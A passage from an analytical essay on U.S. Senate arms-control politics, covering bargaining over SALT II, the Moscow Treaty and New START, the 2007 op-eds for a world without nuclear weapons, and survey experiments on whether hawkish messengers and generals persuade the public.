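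Conservative organizations outside Congress were also debating the treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* described the disagreement as one about assumptions. Supporters thought the two arsenals were essentially equal, so small differences between them did not matter. They also thought a treaty would create goodwill on other issues. Opponents thought that the United States was falling behind, so small differences did matter, and that Moscow was negotiating for purposes of its own. A larger defense budget might satisfy opponents who worried about falling behind, but it would do little for those who thought the Soviets had no real interest in limiting arms.

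### Nunn's price

Sam Nunn belonged mostly to the group that a larger budget could satisfy. He had questions about verification, but he cared more about the defense program, which he thought Carter had neglected. White House aides believed that several senators would follow his lead. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, said in an interview that SALT was so complicated that "it hurts your head," and that senators therefore looked for somebody they could trust.

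As the hearings began, Nunn said he would support the treaty only if Carter substantially increased defense spending. On August 2 he and two colleagues wrote a letter asking for growth of at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had proposed 3 percent. Over five years, the budget would grow by about 16 percent at Carter's rate and by 22 to 28 percent at 4 to 5 percent a year.

Carter had already rejected the idea in public. It would have meant spending more than the Pentagon had requested, at a time of high inflation, and his aides worried that he would appear to be buying votes. He could also lose the votes of senators who favored disarmament. Three of them, including George McGovern, had urged him in March not to violate the spirit of the treaty by building up weapons it didn't cover.

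Carter gave way slowly. He made a partial concession in early October, and on December 12 he announced an increase in defense spending of about 4 percent. Five days later, Nunn joined 18 other senators in a letter that complained about America's "ongoing slippage" against the Soviet Union. Nunn had not promised to vote for the treaty, but he had voted against releasing the Armed Services Committee's report condemning it, and people thought he was leaning toward approval.

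Carter announced the spending increase, but the Senate never voted on the treaty. In August the discovery of a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the hearings and raised doubts about American intelligence. In November Iranians took American diplomats hostage. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in late December, Carter asked the Senate to put the treaty aside. Daalder and Destler write that both governments nevertheless agreed to observe its limits.

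Kreps and colleagues think that Carter came close to winning Senate approval, and that this shows a dove can succeed if he concedes enough. They quote the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who concluded that the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in mid or late August. But in August Carter was still refusing Nunn's terms. If Caldwell is right, the treaty might have passed without the 4 percent, unless Carter would have given in sooner to get an early vote. If he is wrong, we have less reason to think Carter was close. Carter's case shows clearly what a hawk could demand, but not whether meeting the demand would have been enough to win approval.

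### The Moscow Treaty

Bush's negotiators took only five months in 2002 to produce a treaty limiting each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads within a decade. It did not require either side to destroy any warheads, and it had no inspection system of its own. John Kerry, a Massachusetts Democrat, called it "as flimsy a treaty" as the Senate had ever considered.

Bush offered his critics little in response. On verification, officials said the inspections under START I were sufficient and relations with Russia were good. They described the freedom to store warheads as an advantage because the United States could put them back on missiles if needed. They also pointed to $1 billion that the administration had already committed to help Russia secure its dismantled weapons. General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, endorsed the treaty. John Warner, by then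 the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, endorsed it too, citing the Chiefs' support.

Kerry tried to add stronger provisions on verification and compliance. The Senate rejected them 50–45, with Joseph Biden joining Richard Lugar in asking for a resolution without amendments. No senator then voted against the treaty. The main critics were doves, and Bush knew they preferred a modest treaty to none, so he didn't need to offer them concessions to win their votes.

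### The modernization bargain

Obama's officials expected New START to pass easily as well, since it resembled the Moscow Treaty. Its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads looked lower than the Moscow Treaty's, but it counted each bomber as one warhead however many the bomber carried, so by some counts the Moscow Treaty had made deeper cuts. Like the Moscow Treaty, New START did not require either side to destroy warheads. Its main addition was a new inspection system, because the one under START I had expired in December 2009. The new system gave senators more to examine, and some claimed that Obama had compromised on the technology for monitoring Russian compliance, though hawks who distrusted Russia might have been expected to prefer a treaty with its own inspections.

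Republicans also objected that the treaty left out short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia had ten times as many as the United States, that it might restrict missile defenses, and that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008. But much of the criticism was about Obama himself. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, said that people who believed in reaching zero nuclear weapons would not be effective negotiators. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, told Kreps and colleagues that Bush could have said "trust us" to the same legislators.

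The administration therefore went to Jon Kyl, the Republicans' main negotiator. Kyl had a long interest in the subject, and his colleague Lamar Alexander of Tennessee said, "when he talks, we listen." Officials had at least thirty exchanges with Kyl between August 2009 and November 2010. Obama knew that Kyl cared about modernization, so he promised $80 billion for it when he submitted the treaty in May 2010. In November, after Republicans made large gains in the midterm elections, Obama added $4.1 billion, which brought the ten-year total to about $85 billion.

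Kyl withdrew his support that same month. He had argued that Russia got everything from the deal and the United States got little except an achievement for the president. Obama kept the funding offer open and found another supporter in Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican who was also to the right of the pivotal senator. General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, publicly supported the treaty, as did Brent Scowcroft, a national security adviser to Republican presidents. In early December, Kissinger and other former secretaries of state from the previous five Republican administrations endorsed it in an op-ed. On December 18, Obama wrote to the Senate that the treaty would not limit missile defense and that work on a system in Europe was continuing.

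The treaty passed four days later, 71–26. The New York Times reported that no other arms control treaty with Moscow had taken effect after so many final votes against it.

### Did the price cancel the gain?

Critics on the left complained that Obama had failed to deliver on disarmament. He had spoken of a world without nuclear weapons but ended up promising tens of billions of dollars to maintain and renew them. Kreps and colleagues partly agree, since in their model side payments offset some of a treaty's cuts.

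Not all of the $85 billion was a concession to win votes for the treaty, because Obama accepted that modernization was necessary. But he also said that the funds went beyond what he would have preferred. This suggests it is only partly true that, as is usually argued, the treaty's supporters gave up nothing because modernization was coming anyway. The clearest addition is the $4.1 billion from November, about 5 percent of the total. Some of the original $80 billion was also meant to win Kyl's support, but we don't know how much Obama would have requested if he had not needed Republican votes.

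How good the bargain was also depends on what the critics wanted the treaty to do. Replacing an old missile with a new one does not raise the number of warheads, so modernization did not cancel the limit of 1,550 or the inspections while New START was in force. The bargain looks reasonable to anyone who mainly wanted limits and information about Russian forces, but much worse to anyone who wanted the United States to give up its weapons eventually, because new submarines and missiles last for decades and New START has already expired.

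A more practical objection to the reply is that Democrats would have had more freedom to resist modernization if Republicans had defeated the treaty. Republicans could still have demanded it, especially after their gains in November 2010. But the bargain committed a Democratic president and his Senate supporters to a program that many of them might otherwise have tried to cut, and this may have been worth more to hawks than the extra money.

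### What two pairs of cases can prove

| Agreement | Whose support the president sought | What he offered | Did he want it anyway? | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Joint Chiefs | Underground tests, laboratories, readiness to resume testing, better detection | Mostly | 80–19 |
| SALT I | Laird, Joint Chiefs, Jackson | Trident, the B-1, a demand for equality in the next treaty, influence over appointments | Mostly | 88–2 |
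| SALT II | Joint Chiefs, Jackson, Baker, Nunn | Defense growth of about 4 percent | Only in part | None |
| Moscow Treaty | Joint Chiefs, skeptical Democrats | Reassurance about verification | Yes | 95–0 |
| New START | Kyl, then Corker | About $85 billion for modernization, assurances on missile defense | Only in part | 71–26 |

Kreps and colleagues compare SALT I with SALT II and the Moscow Treaty with New START. All four agreements limited long-range nuclear weapons, and in each pair a Republican president signed the first and a Democrat signed the second. Both Democrats had to make more concessions they did not want, as the model predicts. The documents show senators and officials bargaining over defense programs much as the model describes.

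With only two pairs, however, the Democrat would give more in both one time in four by chance, even if party made no difference. The agreements also differed in ways that could by themselves have increased what presidents had to give. SALT II limited the quality of weapons as well as their number, and the Senate considered it during a series of crises. New START had a new inspection system and came after the war in Georgia. Gerald Ford left Carter a nearly complete SALT II agreement, which Kreps and colleagues take as evidence that a second treaty would not necessarily have run into trouble under another president, but Ford never had to get his version through the Senate.

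The pairs also don't show whether a president's party or his reputation mattered more, because both Republicans were known as hawks and both Democrats as doves. Kennedy's case is weak evidence for reputation. He was a Democrat who wanted a larger defense budget, and he got his treaty by promising mostly what he was already doing. But that could also be because the parties were closer together in 1963.

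Bargaining power is a simpler explanation than trust. The likely opponents of a Republican president's treaty are hawks in his own party, who have no better alternative to him, and doves who think the treaty too weak but will vote for it anyway. A Democratic president's opponents include hawks who would be content with no treaty and can therefore demand more for their votes. This would produce the same pattern of concessions even if senators learned nothing from each other's endorsements.

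The Senate vote after Kyl withdrew doesn't show which explanation is better. If Republicans had relied on his judgment of whether the treaty was safe, his opposition should have done serious damage. Yet thirteen of them voted for the treaty, including Alexander, who had said that they listened to Kyl. Corker's support may have reassured them instead. They may also have cared mainly about the modernization money, which was still available, or listened to the former secretaries of state, who held no office and asked for nothing in return. All of these influences were in place by the time of the vote, so we can't tell how much each one mattered.

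## What did the 2007 op-eds for a world without nuclear weapons change?

On January 4, 2007, two Republicans, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and two Democrats, William Perry and Sam Nunn, published a Wall Street Journal op-ed asking the United States to lead the way to a world without nuclear weapons. This was a much more ambitious goal than New START, which Shultz, Kissinger and other former secretaries of state endorsed in December 2010. Other former officials soon supported the op-ed, and President Obama adopted its goal in 2009. There is much less evidence that it changed any Republican senator's vote.

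Shultz had been secretary of state under Ronald Reagan, and Kissinger under Nixon and Gerald Ford. Perry had been Bill Clinton's defense secretary, and Nunn had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. People soon called them the "Four Horsemen," after the riders in the Book of Revelation who bring disaster at the end of the world.

### From Reykjavik to the Wall Street Journal

In October 1986 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik, Iceland, and came close to agreeing to eliminate all nuclear weapons. The deal fell through because they could not agree on limits to Reagan's missile defense program. Twenty years later, Shultz and the physicist Sidney Drell organized a conference about the summit at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Max Kampelman, who had been Reagan's chief arms negotiator in Geneva, read a short paper there urging the world to take up Reagan's goal again.

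David Hoffman, a journalist who had reported from Reykjavik, was in the audience and found the talk "a bit irrelevant and woefully idealistic," as he recalls in *Band of Brothers Against the Bomb*, his Arms Control Association review of Philip Taubman's book about the group. According to Taubman, Shultz had kept his distance from Kampelman's idea but declared his support for abolition after hearing the paper. The op-ed appeared less than three months later. Kampelman and Drell endorsed it but did not sign as authors, as did Admiral William Crowe, who had vouched for the INF Treaty in 1988.

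The authors did not agree easily. Taubman says in the Ploughshares Fund's *Behind the Scenes* that they settled some points very late, and that Kissinger had once criticized Shultz harshly for mismanaging relations with Moscow.

### Why zero, and why steps

*A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007) accepts that nuclear deterrence was essential during the Cold War but says that relying on it has become "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective." North Korea had just tested a bomb, and Iran was enriching uranium. Terrorists might get a weapon, and threats of retaliation would not reliably deter them. New nuclear states also lacked the safeguards against accidents and unauthorized launches that Washington and Moscow had developed over decades.

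The danger grows faster than the number of nuclear states, because any two of them could go to war by mistake. Two nuclear states form one pair, while the nine that existed in 2007 formed 36, though many of those pairs were allies or had no quarrel.

"A World Free of Nuclear Weapons" proposed eight practical steps toward eliminating the weapons. It argued that the steps would not seem "fair or urgent" without the goal of zero, and that nobody would think the goal was realistic without the steps. The reasoning rests on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and the nuclear powers promised to give theirs up over time. States without weapons had begun to doubt that the nuclear powers would keep their promise. If the nuclear powers visibly worked toward zero, the op-ed argued, other governments would do more to stop the weapons from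 spreading.

This was mostly a national-security argument. The authors mention America's "moral heritage" once, near the end.

### From abolition to the laboratories

They published three more op-eds over the next four years, all reprinted in the booklet *Toward a World without Nuclear Weapons* by Shultz, Perry and colleagues. In January 2008 they concentrated on what Washington and Moscow could do soon. They wanted the two governments to extend START I's inspections before the treaty expired in December 2009, discard Cold War plans for massive attacks, and cooperate on missile defense. They compared a world without nuclear weapons to a mountaintop that nobody could yet see. To show how easily things go wrong, they described how an Air Force plane carried six nuclear-armed cruise missiles across the country in August 2007, and nobody knew for 36 hours that the warheads were missing.

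The third op-ed, "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent" (January 2010), kept the goal of zero but asked for more money for the three national weapons laboratories, whose budgets had shrunk sharply over five years. It cited JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, which had found that existing warheads could last for decades but that the necessary expertise was at risk. It argued that confidence in each weapon matters more when there are fewer of them. The first op-ed had contained nothing about maintaining American weapons.

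Obama promised $80 billion for modernization four months later. We can't tell whether the op-ed influenced him, but it probably made the money easier to defend to people who wanted disarmament.

By March 2011 Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn were writing mainly about deterrence. They pointed out that nuclear weapons had not stopped Moscow from sending troops into Hungary, Czechoslovakia or Afghanistan, and they wanted deterrence to depend less on such weapons. But they also wrote that America had to keep a reliable arsenal as long as anyone else had one, and that Washington and Moscow could make only limited cuts if other states were expanding their arsenals.

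### Who changed their minds?

Most obviously, the op-ed made people in Washington more willing to discuss disarmament, which had rarely been a topic for polite conversation, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008). The Los Angeles Times' *'The Partnership' review* attributes the surprise at the op-ed to "who was making" the argument rather than to the argument itself.

Kampelman's experience supports this. He published an op-ed on eliminating nuclear weapons in the New York Times in April 2006, but by Hoffman's account the idea still seemed idealistic when Kampelman repeated it in October. Three months later, four better-known men made a similar case and started an international debate. The comparison is imperfect because their op-ed also listed steps to take and appeared in a more conservative newspaper. Kampelman also had some hawkish credentials, as a conservative Democrat who had negotiated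 for Reagan, so the four may have added fame and a balance of parties more than hawkishness.

By January 2008 the four authors could list 14 former secretaries of state, defense secretaries and national security advisers who had indicated "general support." Half of them, including Melvin Laird, had served Republican presidents. Laird had demanded new weapons in return for backing SALT I. Groups of prominent people in 13 countries published similar op-eds. Most of these people had also left office, but Britain's foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, endorsed the goal of a world without nuclear weapons while she was still in government, and Norway's government sponsored a conference on it. In September 2009 the four attended a summit of the UN Security Council, which unanimously endorsed the goal.

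Obama had already adopted the op-eds' goal in Prague on April 5, 2009, when he committed the United States to seeking "the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons." He added that the goal might not be reached in his lifetime. He also promised to pursue ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty "immediately and aggressively." Acton, Goldschmidt and Perkovich (2009) called the speech the most important statement of nuclear weapons policy in a generation. The next month, Obama received Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn, who had written the op-eds, in the Oval Office.

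He might well have said much the same without the op-eds, since Jimmy Carter had promised a step toward eliminating nuclear weapons in his inaugural address, thirty years before the first one. But the four did give Democrats a reason to call the goal bipartisan. In June 2008 John Kerry wrote in the Financial Times of an "emerging bipartisan vision" that the next president should take up. Jon Kyl, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, then objected in the same newspaper, and Perkovich (2008) answered his objection point by point. Most of the Republicans who shared the vision, unlike Kyl, were retired.

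Little evidence suggests that the op-eds swayed sitting Republican senators. Thirteen voted for New START, but a senator could support a limit of 1,550 warheads without wanting to eliminate nuclear weapons, and the money for modernizing the arsenal gave them another reason to vote yes. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, attributes the Republican support to timing, because Obama waited until after the midterm elections, which gave a few moderate Republicans political cover.

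The test ban treaty is a better measure of the four men's influence on Republicans, who had voted against it almost unanimously in 1999. The first two op-eds both asked for a bipartisan effort to ratify it. Obama promised to try, but he never brought it to a vote.

### The eight steps by 2026

| Step proposed in 2007 | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Increase warning time, to prevent accidental or unauthorized launches | Not done. Washington and Moscow still keep missiles ready to launch within minutes |
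| Cut forces substantially in all nuclear states | Partly done, then undone. New START limited the two largest arsenals but has expired, and China has built up |
| Eliminate short-range weapons designed for forward deployment | Not done. Russia said in 2023 that it had moved some into Belarus |
| Ratify the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Not done. The Senate has not voted on it since 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
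| Secure weapons and nuclear material everywhere | Partly done. Leaders held four summits on this from 2010 to 2016, but Russia skipped the last one |
| Control uranium enrichment and guarantee fuel for reactors | Partly done. An international fuel reserve opened in Kazakhstan, but states still run their own enrichment plants |
| Stop making material for weapons, and phase out highly enriched uranium in civilian use | Partly done. Many civilian sites gave up the uranium, but no treaty bans production for weapons |
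| Resolve the regional conflicts that produce new nuclear states | Not done |

The op-eds can't be credited with everything the table lists as partly done. START I was about to expire, so any president would have had to decide what should replace it. Even Jeff Sessions, the Alabama Republican who thought zero nuclear weapons was a naive goal, would have accepted a five-year extension. Nunn's program had been securing Soviet weapons and material since the early 1990s.

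The four men were disappointed too. In their fifth op-ed, in March 2013, they wrote that the pace of work "doesn't match the urgency of the threat," according to The National Interest's *The Four Horsemen Ride Again* (2013). The other three published another appeal in March 2021, a month after Shultz died. In *George Shultz, Nuclear Statecraft and the Vision for a World Free of Nuclear Weapons*, Kieninger (2021) notes with regret that by then the INF Treaty was gone, and so was the Open Skies Treaty, which had let countries fly over each other's territory to check on military activity.

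New START was the last nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow. Shortly before it expired in February 2026, the Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) reported that Vladimir Putin had offered to respect its limits for another year and that Donald Trump had said he would like to keep them. The arrangement would be voluntary, because the treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021.

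### The case against zero

Some of the first prominent critics had worked for Democratic presidents. Harold Brown had been Carter's defense secretary, and John Deutch had run the CIA under Clinton. In Brown and Deutch (2007), *The Nuclear Disarmament Fantasy*, they supported the strongest possible measures against the spread of nuclear weapons but objected to making elimination the goal. They rejected the link the four had drawn between eliminating nuclear weapons and stopping their spread. If the goal doesn't win extra cooperation from other governments, a country can take most of the practical steps without it.

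James Schlesinger, defense secretary under Nixon and Ford, said the United States would need its weapons "more or less in perpetuity" (quoted in Kirkpatrick's *Why We Don't Want a Nuclear-Free World*, 2009). Nunn replied on television that keeping them forever would mean throwing away the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yet Schlesinger had just led a commission with Perry that called for investment in the laboratories, and the four relied on its findings in 2010. They and Schlesinger agreed on funding the laboratories even though they disagreed about eliminating nuclear weapons.

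Kyl and Richard Perle, a Pentagon official under Reagan, made the fullest hawkish case in the Wall Street Journal in June 2009. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Misinformation* (2009) reprints much of it with a rebuttal. They argued that:

- The world before 1945 had no nuclear weapons and no peace, and no later war has come close to the same carnage.
- If the United States approached zero, a weak state could become a superpower with "a bomb or two."
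- Allies who lost confidence in American protection might build weapons of their own.
- Nobody could verify the test ban, and America might need to test again.
- An aging arsenal would force the country to keep more warheads as insurance.

The Center replied that nobody was proposing to abolish nuclear weapons under current conditions, and that states would first have to settle the territorial disputes that make them want the weapons. It also noted that monitors had detected both of North Korea's small tests, and that a large arsenal does not deter terrorists, who have no homeland to threaten.

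These are reasonable answers to the charge of recklessness, but they don't explain how a world without nuclear weapons would stay that way. Sessions quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who thought countries in such a world would keep plans to rearm quickly, so that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis." The first country to rebuild a few weapons could coerce the rest. In 2010 the four wrote that the laboratories' skills would help to maintain a world without nuclear weapons, because inspectors would need them. Those skills would also help anyone who wanted to build the weapons again, which makes Schelling's worry harder to dismiss. In 2011 the four conceded that the world would have to change in other ways before it could reach zero, but they didn't say how.

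### A president who shared the goal

Sessions thought the goal also made Obama worse at bargaining. In a May 2010 Senate speech, *Consideration of the New START Treaty* (Sessions 2010), he complained that the administration was "so anxious to advance its vision" that it had not used the treaty to get Russian help against Iran. At a news conference on December 21, the day before the final vote, he said that people with a "fundamental philosophy" of going to zero would not be effective negotiators in tense situations.

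Sessions was saying that a negotiator who badly wants a deal gets worse terms. This differs slightly from the credibility problem in the model by Kreps and colleagues, where a dove would sign even a treaty the rival meant to break. But senators could check the terms for themselves, and Sessions did so at length, objecting that the treaty left out short-range weapons, counted long-range missiles with conventional warheads, and barred converting missile launchers for missile defense.

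The four authors' credibility did not transfer to Obama, at least in Sessions's eyes. They had endorsed a goal that people with their records would normally resist, while Obama was a Democrat asking for something he was known to want. Opponents could even use the goal against New START, as the Heritage Foundation's *Dear Mr. Nuclear Fantasy* did when it attacked the agreement as the first treaty on the road to Obama's goal of zero nuclear weapons.

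But Reagan also wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, and Republicans don't usually call him a weak negotiator. Sessions could have answered that Reagan had proved he could refuse a deal, which Obama had not done by 2010. NATO deployed new American missiles in Europe in 1983, while Reagan was president, and he left Reykjavik without an agreement rather than limit his missile defense program.

Sessions later gave critics grounds for a simpler explanation, that his opposition was partisan. In June 2013 Obama proposed cutting deployed warheads by up to a third below New START's limit. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that Sessions told a gathering the next day that if George Bush had proposed 1,000 or 1,100 weapons and said he could still defend America, "that's one thing." The Center took this as proof of partisanship, and pointed out that Bush had cut the total stockpile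 by about half with no complaint from Sessions. Sessions said the difference was Obama's belief in eliminating nuclear weapons. His remark fits both explanations, because Bush was a Republican and had never made abolition his goal.

Sessions had also said in May 2010 that his vote would depend on a firm commitment to modernization. Obama made a large commitment, but Sessions still voted no.

### Can retired officials do a senator's job?

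The White House thought retired officials were useful. After Kyl withdrew his support for New START, it looked for endorsers outside the Senate. Kreps and colleagues consider the most valuable endorsers to be Republicans with arms control experience, such as James Baker and Brent Scowcroft. Retired officials have no election to win and ask for nothing in return, so senators have less reason to suspect their motives.

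But senators can choose which parts of a retired official's advice to use. Kyl and Perle ended their attack on Obama by observing that none of the four wanted to reach zero by neglecting the existing deterrent. They used the four's reputation to support modernization while remaining skeptical of eliminating nuclear weapons. In the Congressional Record (2010), a senator similarly used an op-ed by Condoleezza Rice, Bush's former secretary of state, emphasizing her caveats even though she favored ratifying New START.

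A retired official's endorsement may also be less informative than it looks. Kissinger, who later wrote about the dangers of AI, told Taubman that he signed out of respect for the others and "might not have gone all that distance" alone. One of his friends said he didn't really believe in the goal. Even a sincere endorser can reassure senators only about something specific. In 2007 there was no agreement to vouch for, as there was when Shultz and Kissinger backed New START, a treaty whose limits and inspection terms senators could read.

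Hoffman wished the four would speak out more forcefully as a group. He was especially bothered by the roughly 2,800 American warheads in reserve that New START did not cover. As defense secretary in 1994, Perry had defended keeping that reserve in case reform in Russia failed.

The biggest difference is that in 1991 Nunn was a serving senator and could change his proposal to win votes. That November he dropped the unpopular parts of his aid package, found a Republican partner, and rewrote one of the package's conditions during the debate. In 2007 he and his co-authors could recommend a "bipartisan process with the Senate" on the test ban, but they needed someone in the Senate to start it.

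## Do experiments show that hawkish messengers and security arguments persuade?

Nobody can observe how the New START debate would have gone without the former secretaries of state who endorsed the treaty. But in a survey experiment, researchers can give randomly chosen groups the same story with one detail changed. If the groups' opinions then differ by more than chance would explain, that detail probably made the difference. Such experiments have found that hawks have an advantage with the American public when they try to make peace. It is less clear how much of this advantage would carry over to an outside endorser, a treaty, or the Senate.

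### President Richards leaves the Arctic

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the saying about Nixon and China with a series of survey experiments. An earlier article by Mattes and Weeks (2018), about Donald Trump's coming summit with Kim Jong Un of North Korea, explains one such experiment. In April and May 2017 they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans, who read about a fictional President Richards in the year 2027:

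1. Each person learned that Richards was known as a hawk or as a dove, and that he was a Democrat or a Republican. Chance decided both.
2. Everyone read that relations with China were very tense and that the Arctic was a flash point.
3. Half of them learned that Richards had removed troops and canceled military exercises there. The other half learned that he had changed nothing.
4. They said whether they approved of how he was doing his job.
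5. They learned whether China had answered the gesture with friendship or taken advantage of it, and judged Richards again.

Compared with doing nothing, the withdrawal raised disapproval by 35 percentage points if Richards was a dove and by 12 points if he was a hawk. Mattes and Weeks call the difference, 23 points, the hawk's advantage. If the four groups had about 300 people each, the margin of error on that figure is roughly

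1.96 × √(4 × 0.25 / 300) ≈ 0.11

or 11 points either way, so the true advantage probably lies between 12 and 34 points. This rough calculation treats the survey as a simple random sample. A more careful one might give a wider range, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap this large.

The hawk still lost support by withdrawing, but his reputation made the loss smaller. He gained support overall only if China responded with friendship, and the dove lost support even then. If China took advantage of the withdrawal, both lost support, and the dove lost more.

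Mattes and Weeks found two reasons for the advantage. Voters were more confident in a conciliatory policy when a hawk pursued it, as the theory of the informed speaker with a known bias predicts. They were also more likely to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate. The second reason helps a hawkish president but probably does little for a dovish one with a hawk's endorsement. A senator who backs someone else's treaty may look more moderate himself, but that doesn't make the treaty look safer. So we shouldn't expect a hawk's endorsement to add the full 23 points.

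That number also calls for caution because it measures approval of the president, not support for an agreement. In addition, Richards acted alone, whereas an arms control treaty requires something of the rival and often lets inspectors check compliance. Voters might worry less about a dove who signs a treaty than about one who sends the troops home unilaterally, which would make the hawk's advantage smaller.

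### Does the pattern hold elsewhere?

Mattes and Weeks described the earlier evidence on hawks as "mixed." By 2025 Goldfien saw considerable support for the idea that hawks have an advantage in making peace, including several statistical and historical studies. He also cites research showing that voters punish leaders who seem to cooperate too much with a rival, and that doves may therefore wait for a comfortable lead in the polls before they try diplomacy. If so, the historical record overstates how good doves are at peacemaking, because it mostly shows attempts they made when they were popular.

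Scholars who accept the general idea can still disagree about a particular president. In 2018 Mattes and Weeks thought Trump's reputation would probably help him at home if he made peace with North Korea, but Kreps and colleagues argued in a companion article that he couldn't count on it. Researchers can tell participants in an experiment that a president is a hawk, but a real president has to have convinced the public of that already.

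A hawk's reputation may help him win support for concessions at home but make foreign rivals less willing to reciprocate them, as Goldfien and others have argued. In one experiment, Americans read that a Russian president had closed one of his country's seven Arctic bases. About 30 percent wanted to close American bases in return if he was described as a hawk, and the share was 16 points higher if he was described as a dove. When the story described Russia as the stronger power in the Arctic, fewer than one in five wanted to reciprocate, and the president's reputation hardly mattered. American hawks presumably face similar suspicion in Moscow and Beijing, although the respondents were all American.

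### Hawk or Republican?

Unlike the treaty fights, the Arctic experiment can separate the effect of a president's reputation from that of his party. Mattes and Weeks assigned reputation and party at random and independently of each other, so the advantage they found for hawks isn't just a Republican advantage.

Outside an experiment, voters may guess a politician's views from his party. Joshua Kertzer, a Harvard political scientist, tested this with Deborah Brooks and Stephen Brooks in two national survey experiments, reported in *Do Partisan Types Stop at the Water's Edge?* (2021). They found that Americans have stereotypes of each party's foreign policy that match the parties' actual preferences fairly well. But these stereotypes vary by issue and are generally weaker than those about domestic policy. A Republican who supports a treaty therefore can't rely on his party label to prove that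 he is a hawk. He probably needs a hawkish record of his own, as Jon Kyl had by 2010.

A Democrat might try to build such a record by taking tougher positions, but the evidence on whether voters reward this is mixed. *No Love for Doves* (2017) used surveys from the 2008 and 2012 elections and experiments in which fictional candidates took hawkish or dovish positions on a real threat to the United States. The results went against the common advice that Democrats should become more hawkish to offset the Republicans' advantage on foreign policy. On the other hand, voters tend to see a candidate who would raise defense spending as a stronger leader, even though most of them don't want the extra spending. Winning an election is also different from having the credibility to sell a treaty, and a hawkish position might help with only one of them.

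Party matters more clearly when members of Congress react to what a president does. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) reports two large experiments on representative samples. Respondents read about a president who stayed out of an international crisis, won a concession, backed down from a threat, won a war, or lost one. The stories also varied the president's party and the reaction of the other party in Congress.

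Support from Republicans in Congress raised approval of Democratic presidents who chose peace. Support from Democrats in Congress raised approval of Republican presidents only if they went to war. In both cases the endorsement helped when it went against the endorsers' reputation, much as the theory predicts. These effects on approval were sometimes larger than the effect of winning rather than losing the war.

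This is closer than the Arctic experiment to Obama's situation in 2010, when a Democratic president needed Republican support for a peaceful policy. But it doesn't show that the Republicans had to be hawks, because respondents may simply have reacted to the agreement between the parties. Trager and Vavreck also found that criticism from the other party could be very damaging. When opponents in Congress were critical, a Democratic president could get higher approval by fighting a losing war than by staying out of the crisis. Republican legislators who know this have a reason to withhold their support, or to ask for a lot in return.

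### What a general's support is worth

Generals are an obvious choice of messenger. Kenwick and Maxey write on the Journal of Politics blog that 73 percent of Americans had confidence in the armed forces in 2019, compared with 11 percent for Congress.

*Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) reports experiments in which some respondents learned what senior officers thought of a military intervention before giving their own opinion. The researchers completed nearly 12,000 interviews with national samples. Hearing that officers opposed an intervention increased public opposition more than hearing that they supported it increased support. Golby and colleagues say only that officers can "nudge" opinion under certain conditions.

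If treaties work the same way, a president gains a little from the Joint Chiefs' support and loses more from their opposition. That would help explain why Kennedy worked so hard to win the Chiefs over in 1963, and why their backing was not enough for Carter.

Kenwick and Maxey tested whether a general can help a president defend staying out of a conflict as well as using force. In their national survey experiment, a fictional president discussed a possible counterterrorism raid and said he was following the recommendation of his national security adviser, who was either a general or a civilian. Approval of the president was significantly higher when the adviser was a general, including when the president stayed out of the conflict. The only exception was when a raid clearly succeeded, in which case the type of adviser made no difference.

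If the raid failed, 20.4 percent of respondents blamed the adviser when he was a general, compared with 13.3 percent when he was a civilian, the Journal of Politics blog reports. The share blaming the president fell from 38.6 to 25.8 percent. An officer who vouches for a risky agreement therefore puts some of the military's reputation at risk on the president's behalf, and he may want safeguards first.

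Kenwick and Maxey also examined 798 presidential addresses about military interventions from 1990 to 2013. Presidents tended to mention military advice in speeches with a more negative tone, which Kenwick and Maxey take as a sign that the operation was risky. They also expect presidents to look for officers who already agree with them. Kennedy's choice of General Taylor is an example. The experiment's respondents could not allow for this because they had no way of knowing how the president had chosen his adviser.

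People may not treat a general's view of a treaty the way they treat his view of a war. *Do Soldiers Get a Say* reports an experiment in France, Israel, Britain and the United States in which support for a military operation depended on whether people thought the soldiers favored it. According to the paper, this is because people expect willing soldiers to fight better and care whether soldiers have agreed to face the danger. Neither reason has much bearing on a treaty to limit warheads.

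Military expertise might still matter for a treaty. In *Armies and Influence* (2024), Tyler Jost and Kertzer used a conjoint experiment, which shows people profiles with randomly varied traits to measure how much each trait matters. Respondents chose between cabinet advisers who gave conflicting information, and they deferred heavily to those with military credentials, even on non-military issues. This is more encouraging for anyone hoping that former officers could speak about AI, which is only partly a military subject.

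A general is not necessarily a hawk. People may believe him because he knows more or because they like the armed forces, rather than because he normally dislikes compromise. Arms control proponents who recruit officers for their credentials are relying on a different effect from the one Mattes and Weeks measured.

### The same speaker with a different argument

The Arctic experiment varied the president's reputation, party and actions, but not the argument for conciliation. Every participant read the same description of the danger from China. The hawk's advantage is therefore not evidence that security arguments persuade, even though real hawks usually make such arguments.

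A single experiment could measure both effects by giving four groups the same proposed agreement with different combinations of speaker and argument. The numbers in this table are invented, to show how the comparison would work:

| Speaker | Support after a moral argument | Support after a security argument |
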